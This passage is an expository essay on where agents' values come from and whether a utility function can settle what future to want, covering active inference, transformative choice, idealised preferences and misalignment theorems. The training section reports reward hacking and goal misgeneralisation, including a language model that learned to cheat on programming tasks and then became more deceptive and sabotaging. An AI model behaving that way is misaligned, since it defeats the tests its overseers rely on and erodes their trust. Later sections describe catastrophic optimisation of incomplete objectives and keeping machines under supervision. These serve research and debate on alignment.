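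We can also translate an ordinary utility function u into a goal distribution g. If u makes warm 2 units better than chilly, g has to make warm e², or about 7.4, times as probable as chilly. The two descriptions therefore contain the same information, and explaining where g came from is as hard as explaining where u came from.

The theory adds a second term, which rewards the agent for the information it expects to gain about the world. An ordinary maximiser values information only if it might improve a later choice, but this agent would give something up for information even if no later choice depended on it. Like the penalty for thirst, the extra term is a substitute for planning that takes less computation.

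Some supporters of active inference treat expected utility theory as a special case of it. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, disputes one of their arguments. An agent has two moves in a T-shaped maze. One arm contains a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of −1, the agent can't leave an arm after entering it, and a cue at the bottom of the maze shows which arm is which. Supporters had reported that an expected utility maximiser ignores the cue. But guessing has an expected utility of 0 and checking the cue first has one of 1, so a maximiser that looks two moves ahead will check it.

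Information can't fully explain an agent's values either. An agent that only tried to make its observations predictable would go to a dark, quiet room and stay there. Supporters answer that the agent's goal distribution, g, makes a dark room surprising, because the agent "expects" food and company. This is reasonable, but it means that the agent's values come mostly from g.

In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) try to derive active inference from physics. They start with the probabilities of all the paths that an agent and its surroundings might take. They then interpret the probabilities of external events and observations, before the agent's next actions are specified, as the agent's preferences. On this interpretation, someone who is usually in pain would seem to prefer pain. When they describe how to build an artificial agent, the user specifies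 its preferences. Active inference is therefore a theory of how an agent explores and pursues its goals, and a theory of evolution or learning is needed to explain where those goals come from.

### What training produces

Levine cites two works from 2022 that challenge the view that a machine that learns from rewards gets its values from the reward function its designer wrote. In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that a reward strengthens whatever processes in the machine led to it. The machine may therefore end up pursuing something else that coincided with reward during training, and it needn't have any concept of reward.

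Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simple video game. The agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. Both "get the coin" and "go right" had earned full reward in training, so the reward couldn't determine which of them the agent learned. The taste for sugar is a similar case, because sweetness and nutrition went together in fruit just as the coin and the right-hand end went together in the training levels.

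In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues looked inside a network that Langosco's team had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. They found eleven parts of the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly steer the agent by altering them. But the agent was also drawn to the corner itself, and whether it went there or to the cheese depended on the layout of the maze. So it had learned two goals, rather than the reward function or a single substitute for it.

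In language models, the effects of a reward can also depend on how the prompt describes the task. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat and became more likely to deceive and sabotage in unrelated tests. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated and was rewarded for it, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. In September 2026, Levine said that no theory could yet predict a system's effective utility function from its training, and that developing one would be an important advance.

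### Decisions that change the person deciding

Evolution and training shape an agent's values from outside, but people also make decisions that they know will change their values. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) begins with Pettigrew's long struggle over whether to adopt a child. Pettigrew currently values time with friends more than time with a child, but has seen other people's priorities reverse when they became parents.

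The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what a person values. Edna Ullmann-Margalit had earlier described "big decisions", which transform a person in this way and can't be undone. The person knows this when deciding, and the option they turned down continues to matter to them. Paul adds that the person often can't know in advance what the new life would feel like, so they can't assign it a utility in the usual way.

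Asking whether you will be glad afterwards can mislead you when a choice might change your values. Pettigrew discusses a concern that Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised about nudges, which are small changes to how somebody presents a choice. A common test of a nudge is whether people approve of it by their own standards. If the nudge leads to a transformative experience, they may approve afterwards only because the experience changed their values. It is also possible for every option to fail the test. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it will raise her literary standards, and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay where they are and she will wish she had.

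Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) describes a slower kind of change. A student takes a music class because they want to become someone who loves classical music. They can't yet hear what is good about it, so they may need to promise themselves a treat for staying awake through a symphony. Callard thinks explaining this change poses a dilemma. If the student's new love of music follows from values they already had, they haven't gained a new value, but if it doesn't, they seem to have gained it by chance. Callard answers that the student is guided by the value they are trying to acquire, which they grasp only partly at first and better as they learn.

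Stigler and Becker would say that the same student already wanted appreciation and is investing in the skill of producing it. Both descriptions fit the attendance record, but an investor could in principle say in advance how much appreciation is worth, while Callard's student expects to find out and may later reject their own earlier estimate as ignorant. We could still assign the student a high utility for "becoming a music lover", which would fit the decision to enrol but would not explain how they later come to prefer one quartet to another. However, Callard's account doesn't give us a way to tell in advance whether someone has partly grasped a real value or is mistaken about one, since a person can work just as patiently at learning to love a cult.

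### Which properties count

*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2012) gives a formal model of how preferences change. In the model, a person compares options only by their "salient" properties, the ones that motivate the person at the time. A fixed "weighing relation" ranks the possible combinations of properties. The person prefers one option to another exactly when this relation ranks the first option's salient properties above the second's.

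One example is a choice between four cakes that differ in whether they are sweet and whether they are healthy. The weighing relation ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy" alone, then "sweet" alone, then neither.

| Salient properties | Resulting preferences |
| --- | --- |
| Sweetness and health | Sweet healthy cake, then plain healthy, then sweet unhealthy, then plain unhealthy |
| Sweetness only | Either sweet cake over either plain one |
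| Health only | Either healthy cake over either unhealthy one |
| Neither | Indifferent between all four |

One weighing relation therefore produces four different sets of preferences. Dietrich and List prove that preferences can be described this way if they meet two conditions (and the list of possible sets of salient properties has enough structure). First, the agent must be indifferent between options that have the same salient properties. Second, when a new property becomes salient, the agent's preference between two options that both lack it must stay the same.

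The same idea can explain why people act differently in a game. Suppose two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. A player who notices only their own payoff does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. If the player comes to notice both payoffs and adds them up, cooperating scores 4 instead of 3 when the other player cooperates, and 3 instead of 2 when they don't. The player now cooperates, even though their weighing relation hasn't changed.

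Schwarz points out that decision analysts already had a standard method for assigning utilities to combinations of properties. The model is new in letting the set of salient properties vary. This could make it too flexible, since we might explain any choice by saying that something else had become salient. Dietrich and List reply that one modest assumption makes it testable. If at most three properties can be salient at once, there are only eight combinations, so a person who ranked nine cakes without any ties would refute the model.

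An economist who prefers fixed preferences could say that the person has just learned something new about the cakes. Dietrich and List think this works in some cases, but not for someone who repeatedly switches back and forth. Learning rules out possibilities permanently, so the economist would have to keep adding new ones to explain each switch. They also describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he predicts that the tempting properties of wine would stand out to him there and make him want to drink. He already knows what wine is like, so he isn't avoiding new information.

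The model suits temporary changes like these better than it suits parenthood, because Dietrich and List keep an agent's ranking of properties fixed, and a new parent may come to rank the same properties differently. They also say little about how someone acquires this ranking, which they call a weighing relation, so the question of where values come from now applies to the weighing relation.

### Averaging past, present and future selves

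Pettigrew asks what a person should do when they expect their values to change. Pettigrew's answer is to treat the person as a collective whose members are their past, present and future selves. The person keeps their current probabilities but replaces their current utilities with a weighted average:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × [α₁U₁(a, s) + … + αₙUₙ(a, s)]

Here a is an action, P(s | a) is the probability of state s if the person takes action a, U₁ to Uₙ are the selves' utilities, and the weights α₁ to αₙ add up to 1. Pettigrew treats probabilities and utilities differently because all the selves want accurate beliefs, so none of them can object if the person uses the best evidence available now, though they could object if the person used only today's values.

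In one of Pettigrew's cases, Aneri is choosing between joining the police and working in conservation. She currently values conformity only slightly more than directing her own work, so she would find police work, which leaves very little room for self-direction, frustrating. But people tend to absorb the values of their workplace, and as an officer she would probably come to value conformity more than she does now. To supply some numbers:

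| Job | Present self | Later self in that job | Average with equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Conservation | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With equal weights, she should choose conservation. If the later self has weight w, the police job scores 4 + 5w, so she should take it only if w is above 80 per cent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that her values won't change and she will find the job as frustrating as she now expects, the later self's expected utility falls to 8.5 and the threshold rises to about 89 per cent.

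Past selves can matter too. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician but now wants to study physics, and offers of both arrive on the same day. Suppose her past self gives music 10 and physics 2, and her present and future selves give music 3 and physics 8. She should choose music if her past self has more than about 38 per cent of the weight. Many people would find that hard to accept, which is a reason to give abandoned values little or no weight.

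One objection is that Aneri's present utilities should already include how much she cares about her later values, leaving nothing to average. Pettigrew agrees that this would be right if utilities only summarised choices. But he adopts the mental reading, on which utilities measure what she now wants, and how far she should defer to what she will want is a separate question.

Doubling all of an agent's utilities doesn't change its choices, but doubling the utilities of just one of its selves can change what the rule recommends. If we double the numbers for Aneri's later police self, that self gives the job 18 and the average rises to 11, so she should join the police. Pettigrew therefore has to assume a common scale for all her selves, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't provide. One person's selves may be easier to compare than two strangers, since they share memories and many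 values, but the comparison still needs evidence from outside the theorem.

Even with a common scale, the rule can favour changing yourself into someone who is easily pleased. Suppose a drug would make Aneri delighted to count blades of grass, which her present self values at 0 and her later self would value at 20. With equal weights, taking the drug scores 10, more than either job. Pettigrew's framework lets her give less weight to possible selves whose values are very unlike her own. If she gave the later self a weight below 40 per cent, the drug would score lower than conservation. But the same discount would apply to the music lover whom Callard's student hopes to become, unless we can say what makes one change an improvement and the other a loss.

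Pettigrew also discusses Matthias Hild's objection that the rule's advice can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose you are deciding whether to adopt a child who is equally likely to grow up quiet or lively. Your present self assigns a value of 5 to both outcomes, and all your selves assign 7 to staying childless. If you adopt, you will gradually come to assign 10 to whichever temperament the child is developing and 0 to the other, but for years you won't be able to tell which temperament that is.

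If we list only the outcome "I become a parent", your later self thinks there is an even chance of 10 or 0 and so gives it 5. The average is 5, and you should stay childless. If we list "parent of a quiet child" and "parent of a lively child" separately, your later self gives 10 to whichever is true. With equal weights, adopting then scores 7.5, and you should adopt. An ordinary expected utility maximiser with a single consistent set of probabilities and utilities gets the same answer either way, because the value of the broad outcome is always the average of the narrower ones.

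Pettigrew's solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of your selves will ever care about. This removes the inconsistency and, in this example, implies that you should adopt. It also requires a list that someone facing a transformative choice would struggle to write, since they may not yet have the concepts their later self will use. The rule is probably most useful for changes that other people have been through and can describe, such as joining the police.

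The rule also doesn't specify the weights, and Aneri's selves may disagree about those too. Her present self might want to give a future self who is a police officer little say, while the officer might think the younger Aneri knew too little about the job to deserve much. To average their opinions about the weights, she would need another set of weights.

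## Can a utility function settle what kind of future to want?

A courier looking for the fastest route has a closed question. It can list the routes, everyone measures speed in minutes, and the delivery time will show whether the answer was right. "What should the next thousand years be like?" is an open question. Nobody can list the possible answers, just as nobody in the year 1000 could have listed a world with antibiotics and universal suffrage. People also disagree about what makes one future better than another, and the future they choose will shape the standards of the people who later judge it.

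In the forum discussion *Against utility functions*, one participant similarly argues that a betting office should obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because it has one clear aim and inconsistent odds will cost it money, but that life in general has no such agreed measure of loss. Someone who wants a partner when single, and wants to be single when they have a partner, may be making a mistake or may simply like variety. Another participant replies that this person always wants both intimacy and freedom but hasn't found a way to have both, so the axioms still describe what they are trying to achieve. That is plausible for one person with two known wants, but a large part of a civilisation's problem is finding out what to want.

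### Wanting better wants

The economist Frank Knight thought that working out what to want was a large part of ordinary life. He called life "an exploration in the field of values" (quoted in Econlib, 2013). Economists take people's wants as data, but Knight (1922), in *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation*, argued that data must be stable, and wants by nature grow and change. He thought an ordinary person chiefly wants "more, and better wants". In his view, each goal is partly a means to the next one, and people strive less for what they already like than for what they think they ought to like. When they deliberate, they therefore criticise their own standards rather than compare fixed quantities.

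Knight also argued against treating satisfaction as the only aim. If it were, the best wants would be the smallest and most easily satisfied ones, and we should be sorry whenever somebody acquires a taste for anything difficult. A defender of the model can add "having refined tastes" to the utility function, but must then say which tastes are refined, so the question of which wants are better remains open.

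The organisation theorist James March turned this into practical advice. NYU Stern's *The Technology of Foolishness* lists three articles of faith that March saw in modern society: that purposes exist before we act, that we must be consistent, and that calculation is better than intuition or tradition. In his 1971 essay of the same name, March answered that choosing is at least as much a way of discovering goals as of acting on them. In *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, March (1978) described rational choice as two guesses, one about future consequences and one about future preferences. People had developed many tools for guessing consequences, and the "technology of foolishness" was meant to help with guessing preferences.

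March's main suggestions were to treat goals as hypotheses and to play, which means suspending the usual rules for a while to try out others. For example, a town that doesn't know whether it wants a quieter centre can close a street to cars for one summer and see what people do with it. *Toward a Technology of Foolishness* (Jacobs and Statler, 2021) applies the idea to companies that plan for several possible futures.

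Trying out an option before judging it works best when the trial is small and reversible. A town can reopen a street it closed as a trial, but a civilisation can't try a way of life for a thousand years and then go back. The trial may also change the people who judge it, as parenthood does.

### Idealised preferences

A defender of the model can agree that present wants are a poor guide and apply the model to better ones. The best-known proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), is that a very powerful AI should predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The AI should act only where those predicted wishes agree.

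In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is actually in box B, so his extrapolated wish is for box B. Longer extrapolations are less certain, and may reveal that a person's wishes conflict. The AI should then hold back. The proposal answers Knight quite well, because it treats people's present wants as a starting point and also counts their wish to have better ones.

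Reflection produces a single utility function only if it settles on one set of values. Suppose someone gives adventure and peace a weight of 0.5 each. A good argument for adventure moves adventure's weight halfway to 1, and an equally good argument for peace moves it halfway to 0.

| Which argument they hear first | Weight after one argument | Weight after both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adventure | 0.75 | 0.375 |
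| Peace | 0.25 | 0.625 |

After hearing the same two arguments, the person favours peace in one case and adventure in the other. Hearing them again doesn't settle the preference, because if the arguments keep alternating, the weight ends up swinging between one third and two thirds for ever.

When the arguments are evidence about facts, a careful thinker can remember both and weigh them together, so the order doesn't matter. This works less well when people learn about a way of life by living it, because one experience can prevent another. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), the philosopher David Sobel discusses an Amish life lived in ignorance of any alternative. Someone who has already lived in a modern city can't experience that ignorance, so no single person could compare all the possible lives from experience.

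There are also many ways to idealise a person. Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) that different ways probably lead to different values, and that choosing between them is itself a value judgement. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related point in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) about "laundered" preferences, from which a theorist has removed the effects of bias. Somebody has to decide what counts as a bias or as full information, and the preferences don't determine the answer.

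Yudkowsky anticipated this problem and proposed extrapolating people's wishes in whatever way they would want them extrapolated. But if people disagree about the method, we need another method to combine their views about it. Extrapolation may still settle a good deal. Nearly every method would presumably reject universal torture, for instance, though ranking all the good futures takes much more agreement than ruling out the terrible ones.

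### Keeping several utility functions in play

Since we don't know which utility function is right, we could also give a probability to each of several candidates and keep our options open. In 1979 the economist David Kreps proved that a preference for keeping options open can fit the utility-maximising model. Suppose a diner booking a restaurant for next week is equally likely to want steak or fish when the day comes. The dish they want will be worth 1 and the other 0. A menu with only one of the dishes is then worth 0.5, and a menu with both is worth 1.

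Kreps showed that, with a finite list of options, a diner who meets two conditions chooses as if they had several possible future utility functions and would use the right one when the time came. The diner must never prefer a smaller menu to a larger one that includes it, and an option that adds nothing to one menu must add nothing to any larger menu that includes the first. So the model can handle March's guess about future preferences, at least when the options are known.

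The same reasoning gives a civilisation a reason to wait. Suppose people think functions U₁ and U₂ are equally likely to be right about the future. Plan A scores 10 on U₁ and 0 on U₂, and plan B does the reverse, so committing to either plan now has an expected utility of 5. Waiting a century lowers each plan's score by 1 on both functions, but people have a probability q of learning in that time which function is right. The expected utility of waiting is 9q + 4(1 − q), so they should wait if q is above 20 per cent.

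Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, find a similar benefit for machines. Their robot learns a person's utility function from their choices, then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer to the person. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will stay under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants.

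This is probably the best defence of the model for open questions, but it relies on a common scale, as Pettigrew's average over past and future selves did. If we divide all of U₂'s numbers by 10, U₂ still ranks every lottery the same way. But waiting is now worth at most (9 + 0.9)/2 = 4.95, so people should adopt plan A at once, even if they are sure to learn the truth by waiting. We could require the gap between the best and worst futures to be the same size on every function, but we would have to defend that rule against alternative rules.

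It is also hard to say what q measures. The diner learns which function is right by getting hungry for fish, but it is unclear what would show a civilisation that U₂ was right if different ways of reflecting lead to different answers. The list of candidate functions may also leave out something that matters. If none of them counts the suffering of animals, waiting to find out which is right won't correct the omission. A civilisation that has kept its options open would be better able to respond if someone later noticed the problem. That is a strong reason for caution, though this calculation can't quantify it.

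### Futures on a par

Even a fully informed person might be unable to rank some pairs of futures. The philosopher Ruth Chang defends this possibility in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). She starts from the small-improvement argument, which works like Thornley's test with the egg and the album. Suppose someone compares a future devoted to exploration, E, with one devoted to contemplation, C, and judges that neither is better. Let C+ be the same as C but with slightly better libraries. If C+ still isn't better than E, then C and E aren't equal.

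Many philosophers would conclude that C and E are incomparable. Chang disagrees. She imagines a bad painter, Talentlessi, who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Suppose Talentlessi improves in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. It seems that no small step could turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, although neither is better and they aren't equal. Chang says that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her argument resembles the puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap, so it is less secure than the small-improvement argument. But a utility function can't represent either parity or incomparability, because one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another.

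A defender of the utility-maximising model can say that either C or E is really better and we don't know which. Suppose the difference in value could be anything from −10 to 10, with an average of 0. If the better libraries are worth 1, the average shifts by 1 in favour of C+, so an uncertain maximiser should choose C+ over E. People who still see no reason to choose it aren't behaving like uncertain maximisers. A hidden preference for E might be too strong for the libraries to overcome, but then a slightly improved E should clearly beat C, so such a preference can't explain why someone is unmoved by either improvement.

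We can represent this person with a set of utility functions and count one future as better than another only if every function ranks it higher. Suppose the weight on discovery can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, with the remaining weight on calm.

| Future | Discovery | Calm | Score if discovery has weight 0.4 | Score if it has weight 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | 10 | 4 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
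| C | 4 | 10 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| C+ | 4 | 11 | 8.2 | 6.8 |

C+ beats C at every permitted weight, but neither beats E at every permitted weight. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends representations of this kind. These representations keep much of the standard mathematics, and an agent that plans ahead can use them without falling into money pumps.

Incomparable options also cause trouble when machines learn from people's choices. Developers of language models often ask people which of two answers is better and don't let them decline to choose. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone forced to choose between incomparable answers will look irrational, because they may choose differently each time. In our example, the person might choose C over E half the time, and C+ over E half the time. A standard statistical model would assign C and C+ the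 same utility, even though the person chooses C+ over C every time.

### What strong optimisation destroys

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies conditions under which an approximate utility function isn't good enough. In its model, a person wants more of each of several features of the world, but resources are limited. A machine maximises a function that leaves out at least one of those features.

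Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The machine's function counts only revenue and quality. We can choose a starting point and assume that no feature can fall below 0:

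| Stage | Revenue and quality | Diversity and well-being | Machine's score | Designers' utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The machine helps its designers at first, but later leaves them worse off than when they started. Anyone who checked only its early results would conclude that the utility function was good.

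Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition under which the damage has no limit. Under this condition, a machine that fully maximises an incomplete function will push the person's utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete function exactly when, for each number u, the set of possible states that the person values at u or more is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns often ensure this. The condition fails if the features are perfect substitutes. For example, if utility is revenue plus diversity, and the two can add up to at most 10, the machine can swap one for the other indefinitely without lowering utility.

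Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The machine can hold the features omitted from its utility function at their present level, or people can keep revising the function. At the start of our example, a little more of the shared resource does seven times as much good if it goes to revenue rather than diversity, so revenue is a sensible target. By the midpoint this advantage has gone, and the designers should stop the machine. To do so in time, they must be able to see all four features, and the machine must work slowly enough for them to react.

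A utility function can also include everything people care about and still be wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask what happens if researchers release a machine only after checking that its values are close to human ones. They call the machine's function catastrophic if human value falls to its lowest possible level as the machine maximises the function ever more strongly.

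In one example, a machine controls two railway switches. People value three of the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. The machine's utility function gives the first three the same values but gives the crash a value of 1. It matches people's values for three quarters of the settings, but the machine will choose the crash. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and a single mismatch could still be fatal. Cross and colleagues prove that, in a finite world where people consider no state perfect, only a test that requires a complete match excludes every catastrophic function. In a continuous world, any test that tolerates a small rate of error will accept some catastrophic functions.

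A machine's utility function can include all the right features but trade them off differently than people would. If a restaurant's machine has a utility function that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, it might still spend the whole budget on the cheapest possible meals. This can happen whenever people would hate one of the efficient outcomes, meaning those in which nobody could improve one feature without reducing another.

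These theorems show that catastrophic functions exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and call the function in their proof for continuous worlds, which has a narrow spike at the worst state, "not particularly natural". Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that very capable machines make disaster likely. An untrained robot would fall over and lie there harmlessly, whereas a superintelligent robot with a random goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed function of outcomes does catastrophic harm unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. With the right limit on its capability, the same agent produces valuable outcomes. The argument depends heavily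 on the assumption that pursuing an unrelated goal leaves almost nothing of value, which is plausible for extreme capability.

All these results concern the wrong utility function. Maximising the right one would be fine, but nobody has the right one for open questions, so the results are a reason to use any function we do have with restraint. One way to do this is with a quantilizer, a design by the researcher Jessica Taylor that picks at random from, say, the best 1 per cent of ordinary actions instead of taking the very best. If one ordinary action in a million is disastrous, this quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking a disastrous action each time it chooses.

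### Preferences without reasons

A ranking of futures also leaves out the reasons behind it. Edelman and colleagues give the example of someone who puts their career before their relationships. The ranking looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. When a society turns against slavery, a list of preferences shows only that the order has changed, and gives us no grounds for calling the change progress.

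Reasons matter most in new situations. Someone who values honesty because it makes trust possible can work out what honesty requires of a technology that doesn't exist yet, while a list of their past choices would give them much less guidance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore argue that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. They recommend that designers align an AI system with the standards of its role, such as being a good assistant, and that the people it affects negotiate those standards.

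Preferences dominate research on AI alignment, according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). Of the 94 papers it reviewed, 79 per cent didn't define values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation. Preferences were likely to feature heavily because the review found papers by following citations from four well-known works, most of them about training models on human feedback. Readers agreed about 85 per cent of the time on the questions about preferences and maximising, but only half the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed, so the finding that 53 per cent did so is much less reliable.

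The best reply is that once someone has finished reasoning, they need only a ranking, which a utility function can summarise. That is fair for the courier's route, but reasoning about the next thousand years isn't finished, and people will need the reasons again whenever something unexpected happens. The alternatives have problems too. Roles can have conflicting standards, people born in 800 years can't join the negotiations, and Edelman and colleagues admit that their structured models of value are still mostly theoretical.

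### Searching without a target

If people can't say what the best future is, they might look for good ones without aiming at a specific one. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested a small-scale version of this idea in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They evolved programs that steered a simulated robot through a maze. The usual method breeds new programs from those whose robots ended nearest the exit, while *novelty search* ignores the exit and breeds from those whose robots ended furthest from where others had already been.

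In a maze with dead ends close to the exit, novelty search found the way out in 39 of 40 runs, and the usual method in only 3. The usual method gave higher scores to robots that stopped in a dead end than to those that set off on the correct, roundabout route. But when Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's outer wall, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 40 runs, because robots could always find somewhere new outside.

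Stanley used Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, to breed a picture of a car from one that looked like an alien's face. Someone who wanted a car would not have started with that picture. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman argue that in science and society too, ambitious goals are often a poor guide to the steps that lead to them.

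Novelty is also a score, so the program is still maximising something, but the score depends on everything the search has already found and doesn't measure how good a result is. The researchers still needed the exit to judge whether a program had succeeded, and Stanley recognised the car because he already knew what cars looked like. A computer can also discard thousands of lost robots without harm, whereas a society has to live with its experiments, and some new arrangements would be disastrous in new ways. Lehman and Stanley later developed a version that discards any program below a minimum standard and searches for novelty among the rest. This seems a better model for societies, because their members may agree on which outcomes to avoid long before they agree on a goal.

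### How small is the target?

Exploring with a few minimum standards makes sense if many different futures would be nearly as good as possible. In *Better Futures* (2025), an essay series from the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that probably few would be. A future could be peaceful, rich and free, yet lose most of its potential value through one serious mistake, such as mistreating digital minds or wasting most of the resources in space.

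The argument is strongest if the value of a future is a product of several factors, so that a low score on any one drags down the whole. To see how quickly the target shrinks, suppose each factor is a random number between 0 and 1:

| Number of factors | Chance that the product is above 0.5 | Chance that the average is above 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | 50% |
| 3 | 3% | 50% |
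| 5 | 0.08% | 50% |

If we average the factors instead, half of all futures pass, however many factors there are. The share of futures that pass therefore depends on the shape of the utility function, and people disagree about that shape. Assigning the factors random values is also pessimistic, because people will try to get each one right.

The stakes could be very large if few possible futures are nearly as good as the best one. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival and, if it survives, can expect a future 10 per cent as good as the best. The expected value is then 8 per cent of the best. Removing every risk to survival would raise that to 10 per cent, whereas ensuring that any surviving civilisation reached the best future would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain 36 times as large. The model can therefore help with an open question, because people can use it to find a priority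 they could easily miss. But the 10 per cent figure assumes that we can already say how good an ordinary future is compared with the best, and someone who thinks many good futures are on a par would reject it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection alone will lead everyone to recognise and pursue the best future. They see more hope in compromise. For instance, if one group cares most about wilderness on Earth and another about settling distant galaxies, each can have nearly everything it wants. Such trades don't require agreement on a single utility function, but they get harder when one group wants to prevent what another wants to create.

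MacAskill also suggests aiming for *viatopia*, a state of society from which people could reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. People would still have to judge which states meet that description. They could start with features that many rival views support, such as a low risk of extinction, free discussion and no group powerful enough to impose its own view on everyone else.
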